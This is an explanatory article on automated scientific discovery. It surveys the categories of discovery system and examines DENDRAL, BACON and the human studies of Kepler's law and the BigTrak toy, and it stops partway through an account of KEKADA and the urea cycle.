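# Automated scientific discovery: the main kinds of system and whether human scientists remain essential

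## Four categories of discovery system and the claim about human scientists

Automated scientific discovery, or computational scientific discovery, is the use of computer programs and machines to produce scientific results, such as laws, hypotheses, molecular structures, new materials and mathematical proofs. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence (AI). Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, traces it to a 1966 proposal by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. The first successes came in the 1970s with DENDRAL, which worked out the structures of organic molecules, and BACON, which found numerical laws in tables of measurements. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. DENDRAL, BACON and Adam are all discovery systems, meaning programs or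 machines that produce a scientific result their makers did not put in.

Researchers have long disputed how much such systems still need people. Peter Sozou, Peter Lane, Mark Addis and Fernand Gobet surveyed the field in a chapter of Magnani and Bertolotti's *Handbook of Model-Based Science* (2017). In *Toward Building Science Discovery Machines*, Khalili and Bouchachia (2021) condensed the chapter's methods into four categories and summarized its conclusion as the claim that the role of human scientists "will remain essential for the foreseeable future". Machines have become far more capable since then, and "essential" can mean several things.

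### What counts as a discovery

In the introduction to a 2014 symposium (Addis, Gobet and colleagues, in *Computational Scientific Discovery*), the same four scholars describe science as "fundamentally about explaining phenomena in the world", through an interplay of theories and data. Their 2017 chapter allows for discoveries that do not yet explain anything. It distinguishes direct observational discovery, the discovery of empirical rules, and the discovery of theories.

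Galileo's sighting of the moons of Jupiter was a direct observation. Boyle's law is an empirical rule that, for a fixed amount of gas at a steady temperature, pressure times volume stays constant. The rule fits the measurements but doesn't explain them. The kinetic theory of gases does, by describing a gas as small moving particles that hit the walls twice as often when squeezed into half the space. The distinction between rules and theories is useful but not absolute, as Sozou, Addis and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in the slides for their talk *Computational Scientific Discovery and Cognitive Science Theories*.

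Machines have had more difficulty developing theories than finding equations, which Langley says has always been the most active part of the field. In their 2014 slides, Sozou and colleagues remark that none of DENDRAL, BACON and the robot scientist could develop a complex theory involving a sequence of processes. Other programs could, at least in narrow domains. Langley describes MECHEM, a 1994 program that generated chains of chemical reactions to explain how given starting materials turn into given products.

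Langley also requires a scientific discovery, whether made by a person or a machine, to be expressed in a notation that scientists in the discipline already use, such as a reaction pathway or a differential equation. This condition applies to a system's output, not its internal workings. Langley counts AlphaFold, the neural network that infers a protein's structure from its sequence, among the achievements of automated discovery, although nobody can derive a theory of protein folding from its internal parameters.

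### Search, and what a machine gets before it starts

Most of the field treats discovery as search. In Langley's formulation, the system starts with data, some knowledge of the domain and a space of candidate categories, laws or models, and looks for candidates that describe or explain the data. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the system could in principle produce. Designers define it by specifying a starting point and a set of operators, which are steps that turn one candidate into another, rather than by listing every candidate in advance. The space contains whatever the operators can reach from the starting point.

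Such spaces grow quickly. One system in Langley's review used counts of invertebrate populations to infer a food web of 45 species. Each species could in principle eat any of the other 44, which makes 1,980 possible links. Since each link can be present or absent, there are 2 to the power of 1,980 possible webs, a number about 600 digits long. No computer can check them all, so a system needs *heuristics*, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising candidates without guaranteeing success. The food-web system used knowledge of body size, predation and which species occur together. A rule that predators are always bigger than their prey, for instance, would eliminate half the links but would sometimes be wrong. Khalili and Bouchachia note that systems of this kind perform worse when the space becomes extremely large.

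Before any search can begin, someone has to choose a *representation*, meaning the variables, concepts and notation used to give the problem to the machine. In the food web, people decided that the units were species and that the relation to look for was who eats whom. In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticised the work of Simon, Langley and their collaborators on this point, as *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) recounts. They argued that programs such as STAHLp solved scientific problems only because the modellers had prepared the problems in hindsight, including only the relevant data and organising them so that the heuristics would easily extract the solution.

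If that is right, part of the credit for the discovery belongs to whoever laid out the data. Khalili and Bouchachia accept much of this point, writing that the success of BACON, and of AM and Eurisko, two programs that proposed mathematical concepts, depended largely on a specific and optimal encoding of knowledge. The objection is strongest for rediscoveries, because the modellers already know the answer. In a new discovery, hindsight cannot guide the encoding, although a good guess about which variables matter still can.

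*Induction* is reasoning from particular observations to a general law. Philosophers have long argued over its place in science. Francis Bacon based discovery on logical rules applied to observations, while Karl Popper based it on conjecture and falsification. Langley points out that some discovery problems involve no induction and instead call for abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Abduction relies more heavily on background knowledge. A *verifier* is whatever decides whether a candidate answer is correct, such as a proof checker (a program that checks a formal proof step by step), a test program, a laboratory measurement or a person. The choice of verifier matters a great deal in practice, because software can check thousands of candidates in the time one yeast culture takes to grow.

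### From seven methods to four

The 2017 chapter covers seven groups of methods: massive systematic search within a defined space; rule-based reasoning; classification, machine vision and related techniques; data mining; finding networks; evolutionary computation; and the automation of scientific experiments. Khalili and Bouchachia keep rule-based reasoning, data mining, evolutionary computation and automated experiments, and do not explain where the other three belong. Classification and network finding fit fairly easily under data mining, since a program that learns to tell stars from galaxies in sky surveys, or one that infers which genes regulate which, looks for patterns in data that people have already collected. Systematic search does not clearly fit any of the four. MECHEM, for example, searched reaction pathways exhaustively, within constraints, and preferred those with fewer substances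 and steps.

**Rule-based reasoning** uses explicit rules that programmers write from experts' knowledge. The program applies these rules to the data to narrow down the candidates. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break apart to infer a molecule's structure from the masses of its fragments.

**Data mining** searches large existing collections of data or text for patterns that nobody specified in advance. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate bodies of medical literature and hypothesized that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked the two. Langley is wary of the whole category because data miners usually work with very large data sets and express their results in forms that computer scientists invented, such as decision trees, whereas most sciences have little data and want results in their own notation.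 He accepts that the methods sometimes help.

**Evolutionary computation** repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps those that score best on a *fitness function*. Sozou and colleagues used it to evolve theories of human memory, each a small program built from operations such as "put this item into short-term memory" and "compare two items". The programs had to explain how people perform a task in which they see a picture and, after a delay, pick it out from a pair. With pictures of tools, people were right 95 per cent of the time and took 767 milliseconds on average. The best evolved programs came within 0.2 per cent of the experimental accuracy and 0.025 milliseconds of the response time. The fit is excellent, but it covers so few numbers that many different programs could presumably fit them just as well.

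In **automated experiments**, the machine controls data collection. In a *closed loop*, it picks an experiment, runs it and uses the result to pick the next one. Adam worked this way on yeast. In 1990, Jan Żytkow and colleagues had connected an earlier program, Fahrenheit, to a portable electrochemistry laboratory. Fahrenheit found numerical laws in its measurements and ran further experiments to test them.

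A discovery system can easily belong to two of the four categories, because rules, data mining and evolution are ways of generating candidates, while automated experiments are mainly a way of testing them. Adam, for example, held its background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic and tested the hypotheses with a robot.

Language model agents, which arrived after the 2017 survey, have blurred the categories further. These are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that use tools such as code, databases and search to plan and carry out tasks with many steps. The earliest example in King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is Coscientist, a 2023 system that combined language models with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. A single agent can mine the literature, write and run an evolutionary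 search, and then send instructions to a robot. King therefore sorts current systems by how much of the research cycle they cover. His classes start with predictive models, followed by agents that work only on computers, then laboratories that choose their own experiments, and finally the "AI Scientist", which also forms and revises hypotheses.

### What "essential" could mean

People could be essential in practice, meaning that without them today's work would fail or come out worse. King, who built Adam and expects machines to transform science, still rates human scientists higher than machines on physical grounding, flexibility, tacit understanding of experiments and social intelligence. Langley describes a division of labour in which designers can decide whether to automate each component of discovery or reserve it for people, depending on how hard it is to automate, how much effort it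 takes a person and what scientists prefer. They can revise these decisions as the techniques improve.

A much stronger claim is that people are essential in principle, because discovery requires something no machine could have. According to *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (2010), belief in a uniquely human "divine spark" dominated academic thought until late in the twentieth century, and a series of programs that repeated historical discoveries and made new ones gradually weakened it. Stuart describes the usual way of framing the possibility of machine discovery as functionalist, meaning that what matters is whether a machine can do some crucial part of the work, whatever it is made of. On that view, one clear success refutes the claim for that part of the work. A defender of the claim can reply, following Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, that the crucial part was the representation,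 which people supplied.

People could also be essential because someone has to answer for the result. King warns that AI Scientists could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and he wants accountability and a complete record of where each result came from. Even if a machine did every step of a piece of research better than a person, a journal or regulator could still insist that a human take responsibility for it.

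The 2017 claim reads most naturally as a practical one, because "for the foreseeable future" sets a time limit that a claim about what is possible in principle would not need. The chapter's abstract is more cautious than this one-sentence claim. It says the chapter will discuss how far discovery will continue to require human input, and the table of contents gives that closing discussion at most two pages. In 2014 the authors argued that the human scientist was "not about to be made redundant" because people must make sensible assumptions about the operators and interpret the results in context.

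Practical claims can go out of date. AI researchers have set themselves the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and King thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

### Six questions for each system

Even the practical claim is too coarse to test as it stands, because scientific work has many parts and a machine may take over some of them and not others. The list of tasks in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) includes formulating significant problems, finding laws hidden in data, inventing new representations, testing theories and designing experiments. Six questions cover similar ground and apply to any discovery system:

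- Who chose the question?
- Who supplied the representation?
- What generated the candidates?
- What tested them?
- Who judged the result valid?
- Who judged that it mattered?

Testing a result and judging its validity are different jobs, though they can look the same. A proof checker may accept a proof of a statement that turns out, on reading, to differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind. A laboratory robot may report growth in a dish when a contaminant caused it. In both cases, a person or system still has to decide whether the test result settles the question.

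King does not consider predictive models such as AlphaFold scientifically autonomous, however valuable their predictions are. In his description, people define the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and specify the measure of success, and the model generates the predictions.

People who build these systems have given the least attention to choosing questions and judging their importance. King lists picking out questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the things humans still do better. Langley's review breaks discovery into eight component abilities, from forming taxonomies to designing measurements, but he names problem formulation among the topics he left out.

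## DENDRAL: inferring molecules from rules

DENDRAL was a set of rule-based programs for inferring molecular structures, developed over many years. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, trace it to an algorithm by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg for listing every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, told Lederberg he needed a problem for studying how scientists form hypotheses from data, and Lederberg suggested identifying molecules from their mass spectra. NASA was planning to look for life on Mars, and Lederberg also wanted a way to identify compounds there that no library on Earth had catalogued.

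### What a mass spectrum contains

A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains without knowing how they connect. For example, 3-octanone has the formula C8H16O (eight carbon atoms, sixteen hydrogens and one oxygen), but hundreds of other molecules could have the same formula. Such molecules, called isomers, can have quite different properties.

A mass spectrometer gives indirect evidence of the connections. It bombards a sample with electrons, which break many of the molecules and leave some of the pieces with an electric charge. Electric and magnetic fields then sort the charged pieces by mass. The *mass spectrum* is a list of masses, or peaks, each with an intensity that reflects how common pieces of that mass were, scaled so that the highest peak is 100. On the usual scale a hydrogen atom weighs 1, a carbon 12 and an oxygen 16, so an intact molecule of 3-octanone weighs 128.

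Inferring a molecule's structure from the peaks in its mass spectrum is difficult because different fragments can have the same mass, fragments can break again, and atoms sometimes move within a molecule before a bond breaks. Physical theory can predict the likely fragments of a known structure, but it can't be used to calculate the structure from the fragments. DENDRAL therefore proposed structures and checked them against the spectrum.

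### Plan, generate and test

Lederberg's algorithm represents a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. The only chemistry it uses is valence, the number of bonds that each kind of atom forms (four for carbon, two for oxygen). From a molecular formula, it produces every permitted arrangement exactly once. *Heuristic DENDRAL* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) compares it to the part of a chess program that lists the legal moves. Lederberg's algorithm defines the search space, which the rest of the program has to cut down.

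The first stage is **planning**, which uses rules that each link a pattern of peaks to a group of atoms. If the pattern is present, the program adds the group to GOODLIST, and every candidate must contain it. Otherwise the group goes on BADLIST, and no candidate may contain it. BADLIST also has permanent entries for arrangements too unstable to exist. The team compiled these by running the generator and adding whatever looked chemically implausible in its output.

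The program then generates molecules by treating each required group as a single large atom and building around it. Each time it adds an atom, it checks whether the partial molecule contains a forbidden group. If so, it rejects the fragment and never builds the larger molecules that would have grown from it, which takes far less work than rejecting the finished molecules one by one.

**Testing** uses a program called the Predictor, a rough simulation of a mass spectrometer. It breaks the bonds of each candidate in turn, applies rules for the movement of hydrogen atoms and predicts a spectrum. A second program discards any candidate with an important predicted peak that is missing from the real spectrum, and ranks the others by how many important peaks they account for. The team had first tried purely numerical scores, but these did not reflect that some peaks carry much more chemical information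 than others.

### The ketone rule and 3-octanone

A ketone is a molecule in which a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom sits between two other carbons. This carbon-oxygen pair, the carbonyl group, has a mass of 28. In 3-octanone it has a two-carbon chain of mass 29 on one side and a five-carbon chain of mass 71 on the other, so the whole molecule has a mass of 29 + 28 + 71 = 128.

The bonds next to the carbonyl group break easily. If the long chain comes off, the remaining piece weighs 29 + 28 = 57. If the short chain comes off, the remaining piece weighs 28 + 71 = 99. Both pieces include the carbonyl group, so adding their masses counts it twice, and 57 + 99 = 156 = 128 + 28. DENDRAL's rule generalises this. For a molecule of mass M, it requires two peaks x₁ and x₂ such that

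x₁ + x₂ = M + 28.

At least one of the peaks at x₁ and x₂ must be high, meaning an intensity above 10. There must also be high peaks at x₁ − 28 and x₂ − 28, because the pieces often then lose the carbonyl group as carbon monoxide.

The measured spectrum has peaks at 57 (intensity 80), 99 (31) and 71 (36). The rule also requires a peak at 29, but the recording starts at 41. The peaks at 71 and 85 also add up to 156 and meet every condition. Taken alone, that pair would point to 4-octanone, which has chains of three and four carbons. The general rule can therefore establish that the molecule is a ketone without determining the position of the carbonyl group.

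Narrower rules determine the position of the carbonyl group. The rule for ethyl ketones, which have a two-carbon chain on one side of that group, requires high peaks at 57, 72, M − 29 and M − 57. For 3-octanone, these peaks are at 57, 72, 99 and 71, with measured intensities of 80, 44, 31 and 36. The rule for ketones with a straight three-carbon chain requires a high peak at 86, where the measured intensity is only 2. The program therefore puts ethyl ketone on GOODLIST and the other ketone families on BADLIST.

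Valence alone allows 790 ring-free arrangements of C8H16O, and 698 of them are chemically stable. Buchanan and colleagues counted 40 ketones among the stable ones. The planning rules narrowed these to 3-octanone and two ethyl ketones with branched chains.

The test then ranked one of the branched molecules first because it accounted for five important peaks, while 3-octanone accounted for four and tied with the third candidate. The Predictor produced a peak at 72 for the branched molecule but not for 3-octanone. The real spectrum of 3-octanone has a strong peak there, and the planning rule requires one for every ethyl ketone, so the planning rule and the Predictor were inconsistent. The method did better on 4-octanone, where planning left two candidates and the test correctly rejected one because its predicted peak at 100 was missing from the real spectrum.

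Later versions applied the same reasoning to larger molecules. In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1980) give the example of estradiol, a hormone with two oxygen atoms on a skeleton of 18 carbons. The chemist enters the skeleton and five ways in which such molecules tend to break. For each break, the program finds which division of the oxygens between the pieces best fits the spectrum. One break places exactly one oxygen on atoms 1 to 10, and the others rule out atoms 11 to 16 and 18, so the second oxygen must be on atom 17. The program also correctly identified the compounds in unseparated mixtures of estrogens, which requires too much cross-checking for a person to do thoroughly by hand.

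### Meta-DENDRAL: learning the rules from examples

Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum described the original program as a solver of "scientific induction problems" in their 1969 memo *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*. Its reasoning was closer to what Langley calls abduction, since it used existing chemistry to explain one spectrum. Meta-DENDRAL did perform induction, taking a set of known molecules with their spectra and producing general rules about how such molecules break.

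Meta-DENDRAL worked in three stages. The first listed the breaks that could explain the peaks in each molecule's mass spectrum, using a deliberately loose theory with constraints such as ruling out breaks in double bonds and allowing at most two hydrogen atoms to move between pieces. The second stage looked for what the broken bonds had in common. It started with a description general enough to fit any bond, then added details about the neighbouring atoms for as long as the evidence improved. The third stage removed redundant rules, merged overlapping ones and adjusted those that predicted peaks absent from the data.

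The group published the results in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. The program rediscovered the known patterns for two families that chemists already understood, aliphatic amines and estrogens. It also found rules for three families of ketoandrostanes (steroids with one, two or three carbonyl groups), for which nobody had published general rules.

A better test of the new rules is whether they can pick out the right molecule. In their 1980 book, Lindsay and colleagues used the rules to predict a spectrum for every possible ketoandrostane in a family, then ranked the candidates against real spectra. The rules for molecules with one carbonyl group discriminated poorly because they often predicted the same pieces for every molecule. Among the 55 candidates with two carbonyl groups, the correct one came first for three of the nine compounds tested and between third and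 sixteenth for the other six, compared with an average rank of 28 for random guessing. Among the 165 candidates with three groups, the correct one ranked between third and twentieth for all eight compounds, compared with a random average of 83. The rules captured some real chemistry, but a chemist would usually have needed more evidence to identify the compound.

### Why the rules were hard to extend

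King calls DENDRAL the world's first expert system, a program that performs at a specialist's level by applying a large store of specialist knowledge. Lindsay and colleagues, three of whom led the project, consider "first" debatable, but agree that the knowledge mattered more than the reasoning method. Acquiring that knowledge was slow. When Lederberg showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, Djerassi saw how little chemistry it contained and assigned members of his laboratory to help. One of them, Alan Duffield, worked with the programmer Bruce Buchanan almost daily.

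According to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, the programmers drew the rules from long interviews with Lederberg and other experts. Much of this knowledge had never been fully written down, even for chemists. Lindsay and colleagues estimate that encoding it took thousands of hours. The work produced roughly 50 rules for interpreting spectra, about half a dozen for each family of compounds. The rules for ketones were of little use for amines, so each new family required more interviews. Meta-DENDRAL shortened this work, but people still had to collect spectra of known compounds and choose the terms it could use to describe a bond's surroundings.

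Hand-written rules also limited what the program could find. If a rule wrongly put a group on BADLIST, the generator never built a molecule containing it, and no later test could recover a correct answer that included that group. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the program needed strong assumptions to reduce the candidates to a manageable number. The graph representation was another limit because it left out most of a molecule's three-dimensional shape. Even adding rings, which are common in organic chemistry, required new mathematics to ensure that the generator produced every possible structure exactly once.

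Few chemists used the complete system. The most useful part was CONGEN, a generator that let chemists enter their own constraints, and researchers applied it to insect secretions, marine sterols and drug-like compounds. Lindsay and colleagues describe its useful range as narrow. It helped most when it returned between about a dozen and a hundred candidates. If it returned only a few, the chemist could probably have solved the problem unaided, and a thousand were too many to solve it.

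They also ran the program on about a dozen published identifications, using the constraints that the chemists had reported. It often found other structures that fitted. But further experiments supported the chemist's original answer in every case except one, where the chemist accepted that a few of the alternatives he had overlooked might be correct. The program was more thorough than the chemists, but they may have used knowledge that they left out of their papers.

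### Identifying molecules from spectra today

Modern laboratories often use tandem mass spectrometry, in which an instrument selects charged molecules of one mass, breaks them and measures the pieces. The simplest software compares the result with a library of recorded spectra, which works only if someone has already measured the compound. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) cites a common estimate of 10^60 possible molecules of limited size made from five common elements, so libraries can cover almost none of them.

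ICEBERG, a neural network from 2025, tries to identify unrecorded compounds much as DENDRAL's test stage did. It predicts a spectrum for each candidate molecule and ranks the candidates by how similar their predicted spectra are to the measured one. Like Meta-DENDRAL, it learned from examples how molecules break, but it had far more examples. On a standard set of spectra, it ranked the correct molecule first about 40 per cent of the time.

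Identification is much harder without a list of candidates. DiffMS, another 2025 system, builds a structure directly from the spectrum and the chemical formula. Its first answer was exactly right for about 2 per cent of the spectra in MassSpecGym, a benchmark whose test molecules differ substantially from the training examples, and for about 8 per cent in an older collection. These figures are not directly comparable with DENDRAL's, because DENDRAL worked on small, well-understood families and a different kind of spectrum. But the difference between ICEBERG and DiffMS suggests that a good list of candidates still helps a great deal. ICEBERG cannot identify a molecule missing from its list, just as DENDRAL could not identify one that its BADLIST excluded.

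### The six questions

Lederberg and Feigenbaum chose the problem DENDRAL would work on, and Lederberg supplied the representation of molecules as graphs. The generator produced candidate structures, and the Predictor tested them against measured spectra. Meta-DENDRAL produced candidate rules. Chemists judged whether an answer was valid, often with further experiments, and they alone decided which compounds were worth identifying.

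## BACON: finding laws in numbers, and how people do it

DENDRAL worked because chemists spent thousands of hours supplying it with knowledge. BACON, which Pat Langley began building at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, had no built-in knowledge of physics or chemistry, only a few general rules for comparing columns of numbers. Langley presented it in *BACON* (1977) as a program that discovers simple laws like those of the early physicists. It is named after Francis Bacon, for his idea of working up from observations to laws.

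BACON's purpose was largely psychological. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) complained that words such as "incubation" and "intuition" only label the parts of discovery that scientists cannot report. They wanted a theory precise enough to run on a computer. If a program with simple rules could get from the original data to the law, such rules would be sufficient to explain that step, even if the historical scientist had taken a different route.

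### Ratios, products and constants

BACON is a production system, which means a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. The program repeatedly compares the conditions with the contents of its memory and carries out the actions that apply. Kocabas (1991), in *Computational models of scientific discovery*, counts 16 rules, many of them for collecting data and tidying the memory. These do most of the discovering:

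- If a quantity has the same value in every case, infer that it always has that value.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, consider their product.

Another rule checks whether one quantity is a linear function of another. BACON adds each new ratio or product to the table as if it had been measured, then applies the rules to it too. Dividing one rising quantity by another cancels some of the growth, and multiplying does the same for quantities that move in opposite directions. Since the rules use only the direction of change, the first ratio or product often still shows a trend, and the program needs further steps to remove it.

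Kepler's third law shows how this works. It relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. Three imaginary planets with convenient numbers are enough:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. The program stops and reports that D³/P² is constant, so the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance.

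Real measurements are not so neat. Kocabas ran a version of BACON on the figures for Mercury, Venus and Mars, with periods in days and distances in millions of kilometres. The program reached D³/P² by a slightly different route, through D²/P², and got values of 25.2, 24.9 and 24.8. It accepted them as constant because the user had allowed deviations of up to 5 per cent from the average. Jupiter was not in the data, but its distance of 778 million kilometres from the Sun and its period of 4,333 days give a similar value, 25.1.

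### What later versions added

The first BACON could handle only two variables, but BACON.3 could handle more by changing one at a time and holding the rest constant. For example, a gas has pressure p, volume V, temperature T and amount n. With T and n fixed, p falls as V rises, and their product pV is constant. At another temperature pV is again constant but has a different value, so the program treats these values as new data and compares them with T. If T is measured from absolute zero, pV/T is constant. Repeating the procedure for different amounts of gas gives pV/(nT), which is the same for every amount. Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reports that the program found versions of this ideal gas law, Kepler's third law, Coulomb's law for electric charges, Ohm's law, and Galileo's laws for pendulums and constant acceleration.

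BACON.4 could also invent a quantity that nobody had measured. Suppose an experimenter connects three batteries, labelled only A, B and C, to wires of different resistance. For each battery, the current times the resistance is constant, but the constant differs from battery to battery. BACON.4 stores each constant under its battery's label, as a property that physicists call voltage.

The most elaborate example is Joseph Black's law of specific heat, from about 1760. Equal volumes of hot and cold water settle at the average of their temperatures, but water and mercury do not. If someone mixes water at 20 degrees with the same volume of mercury at 80, the result is about 39 degrees rather than 50. This confused Black's predecessors, who expected the heavier liquid to have more influence. Black gave each substance a number of its own, the specific heat c. For masses m₁ and m₂ at temperatures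 t₁ and t₂, the final temperature is

f = (c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂) / (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂).

In the derivation that Bradshaw and colleagues describe, BACON.5 starts with two equal samples of water and varies the temperature of one. It finds that the final temperature is a linear function of the varied temperature, with a slope of one half. It then assumes that the other temperature will behave in the same way, because the two samples play symmetrical roles, and checks this against the data. It treats the masses similarly. When mercury replaces the water in the first sample, the formula no longer fits without a new coefficient, which the program creates. The same coefficient works when mercury replaces the water in the second sample. This reuse is important because a coefficient chosen to fit one experiment doesn't explain that experiment unless it also works in others.

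Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1981) report in *BACON.5* that the same techniques recovered Snell's law of refraction and the conservation of momentum. Two years later they outlined a version, not yet built, that would assume from the start that mixing conserves heat. This assumption fixes the form of Black's law, so the program would need the data only to find the specific heats and would do almost no search. They remark that the law then looks so obvious that it is hard to see why able scientists had struggled with it.

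### Did the programmers do the hard part?

That remark comes close to conceding the objection of Chalmers, French and Hofstadter that modellers prepare the problem in hindsight. Kepler's law is a good test of this objection. Every law BACON can reach by multiplying and dividing two columns has the form "D to some power times P to some power is constant". If the powers are whole numbers between −3 and 3, there are only 16 such laws, and a computer or a patient person could try them all. The search is small because someone has already reduced the solar system to two columns of numbers. One of those columns is distance from the Sun, which is the natural thing to measure only if the planets go round the Sun.

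The history of Ohm's law is similar. Bradshaw and colleagues list it among the discoveries in which the data came before any substantial theory. But they also say that Ohm needed a steady source of current, an instrument to measure it and the idea of varying the length of the wire, and that finding the law was straightforward once he had these.

BACON could do a little to correct a poor choice of variables. BACON.3 could detect that a variable made no difference and ignore it, and BACON.4 could add properties such as voltage and specific heat. But the user still named the variables, and the method of changing one at a time works only where an experimenter can control the others, which is impossible with planets, for example. Later programs relaxed this requirement. LAGRANGE, from 1993, worked from observations of a changing system and calculated rates of change from them. Its successor LAGRAMGE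 solved problems that LAGRANGE could not, because experts used their knowledge of the subject to write a grammar of the equations worth considering.

BACON's handling of noise was cruder. Bradshaw and colleagues claim only a "modest capacity to ignore noise". The user sets a percentage tolerance, and the program treats values as constant if they all lie that close to their average. In Kocabas's run the three values of D³/P² differed from their average by up to 1 per cent, so a tolerance of half a per cent would have made the program reject Kepler's law. A tolerance of 5 per cent would make it treat 24, 25 and 26 as constant, though they may be part of a steady rise. Errors can also reverse the order of two values in a column, and then the rules for rising and falling quantities may not apply.

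These weaknesses can be partly repaired. Miller and Banerjee, in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program in a modern programming language and made it more resistant to noise. On small data sets, in specific settings, it beat PySR, a current program for fitting equations to data. BACON's successors, such as Eureqa, which evolves its equations, search far more formulas and so have more ways to fit a few points by accident.

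The objection therefore succeeds against Bradshaw and colleagues' strongest claim, that data-driven induction can reach discoveries of the first importance "unaided by theoretical concepts", because the concepts were in the column headings. It is weaker against their narrower claim that simple rules are enough to get from a table to a law, because BACON did that for about a dozen laws. Whether people use similar rules is a separate question, which psychologists could test in a laboratory.

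### Giving students Kepler's data

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers represented or where they came from. They asked for a law that summarised the numbers and tape-recorded the participants as they worked. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close.

In the recordings, people try one function after another, using rules of thumb much like BACON's. The researchers found no sign of a special creative process in the successful participants, only the kind of search people use on any problem. They conclude that someone with the intelligence to do well at a good university can rediscover the law under conditions rather similar to Kepler's.

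"Rather similar" is a generous description, because the participants knew that a law existed and that it connected two particular columns. Kepler had been looking for a link between distance and period since the 1590s, among many other possible patterns in the heavens, and published this one in 1619. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary problem solving can cover the last step, finding the formula once the two variables are chosen, but it cannot explain how Kepler reached that step. Even with the columns in front of them, nine of the 14 participants did not get close.

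Removing the labels also guarded against participants remembering the answer, since some had presumably learned Kepler's law at school. A language model could recognise the numbers even without labels, because its training text contains the law many times and very likely the planetary figures too. If it recovers a textbook law, that is weak evidence of discovery. A fair test would use a law that nobody had published and data invented to fit it.

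### Searching for hypotheses and experiments at once

BACON either receives its data from users or requests them in a fixed order. Scientists also have to decide what to try next. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, Klahr and Dunbar (1988) describe discovery as two searches that guide each other, one through a space of hypotheses and the other through a space of experiments.

They studied this with BigTrak, a toy tank that runs short programs typed on a keypad, such as "forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15". Twenty students learned every key except the one marked RPT, which takes a number N. They then had 45 minutes to find out what it did while thinking aloud. RPT makes the tank repeat the last N instructions once. With RPT 2 at the end, the program above would make the tank fire and turn a second time.

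*Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) reports that 19 of the 20 succeeded, after an average of about 20 minutes and 18 programs. None began with the right idea, and 17 assumed that N was the number of repetitions, as it is for the other keys. One student predicted that the tank would go forward six units, but it went four. The next experiment seemed to confirm his revised hypothesis, and the one after that contradicted it. He reached the correct rule after only four different experiments.

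Some experiments were much more useful than others. The result of a program with a single instruction followed by RPT 1 fits nearly every plausible hypothesis, so it rules out very little. The result of a program with three or more different instructions, and N greater than 1 but less than the number of instructions, fits only the correct rule among the common guesses. Thirteen students, whom the researchers call Experimenters, found the rule by running such a program, often after several trials with no stated hypothesis. The other seven, called Theorists, saw from enough failures that N could not be a count, then thought of its correct role without needing such a program.

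In a second study, ten new students had to list all the ways RPT might work before trying it. Five listed the correct rule. All ten then solved the problem in about six minutes on average, and those who had missed the rule found it only after running one of the informative programs. The first group took 20 minutes, so listing the possibilities first may have helped, but the groups were small and made up of different people.

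Children did far worse. Of 22 pupils in the third to sixth grades, all with 45 hours of programming lessons, two found the rule, but 14 said they were certain they had. They tended to keep assuming that N was a count and to change only the details, and they didn't check whether the new version fitted what they had already seen. Most of the difficulty in BigTrak therefore lay in giving up a wrong idea of what N meant. BACON never had to do anything similar, because its rules did not depend on what its variables meant.

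Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, later added two more searches, one for ways of representing the data and one for types of experiment. In BACON's case, people did both searches.

### KEKADA and the urea cycle

KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon described in 1988, chose experiments as well as hypotheses. It reconstructed the work of Hans Krebs, who in 1932 discovered with Kurt Henseleit how the liver turns ammonia into urea. Krebs had noticed that ornithine, an amino acid, greatly increased the amount of urea that liver tissue produced. A little ornithine can produce a lot of urea because it is reused in a cycle. Ornithine combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to form citrulline, citrulline takes up more ammonia to become arginine, and arginine splits into urea and ornithine.

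Kulkarni and Simon took their account of the research from the historian Frederic Holmes, who had interviewed Krebs and used his laboratory notebooks. Before each experiment, KEKADA sets an expectation, such as a range for the rate at which urea should form. If the result falls outside the range, as with the ornithine effect, a rule adds it to the program's list of problems. Other rules then choose which problem to investigate next, propose hypotheses, select experiments and adjust the program's confidence in each hypothesis.

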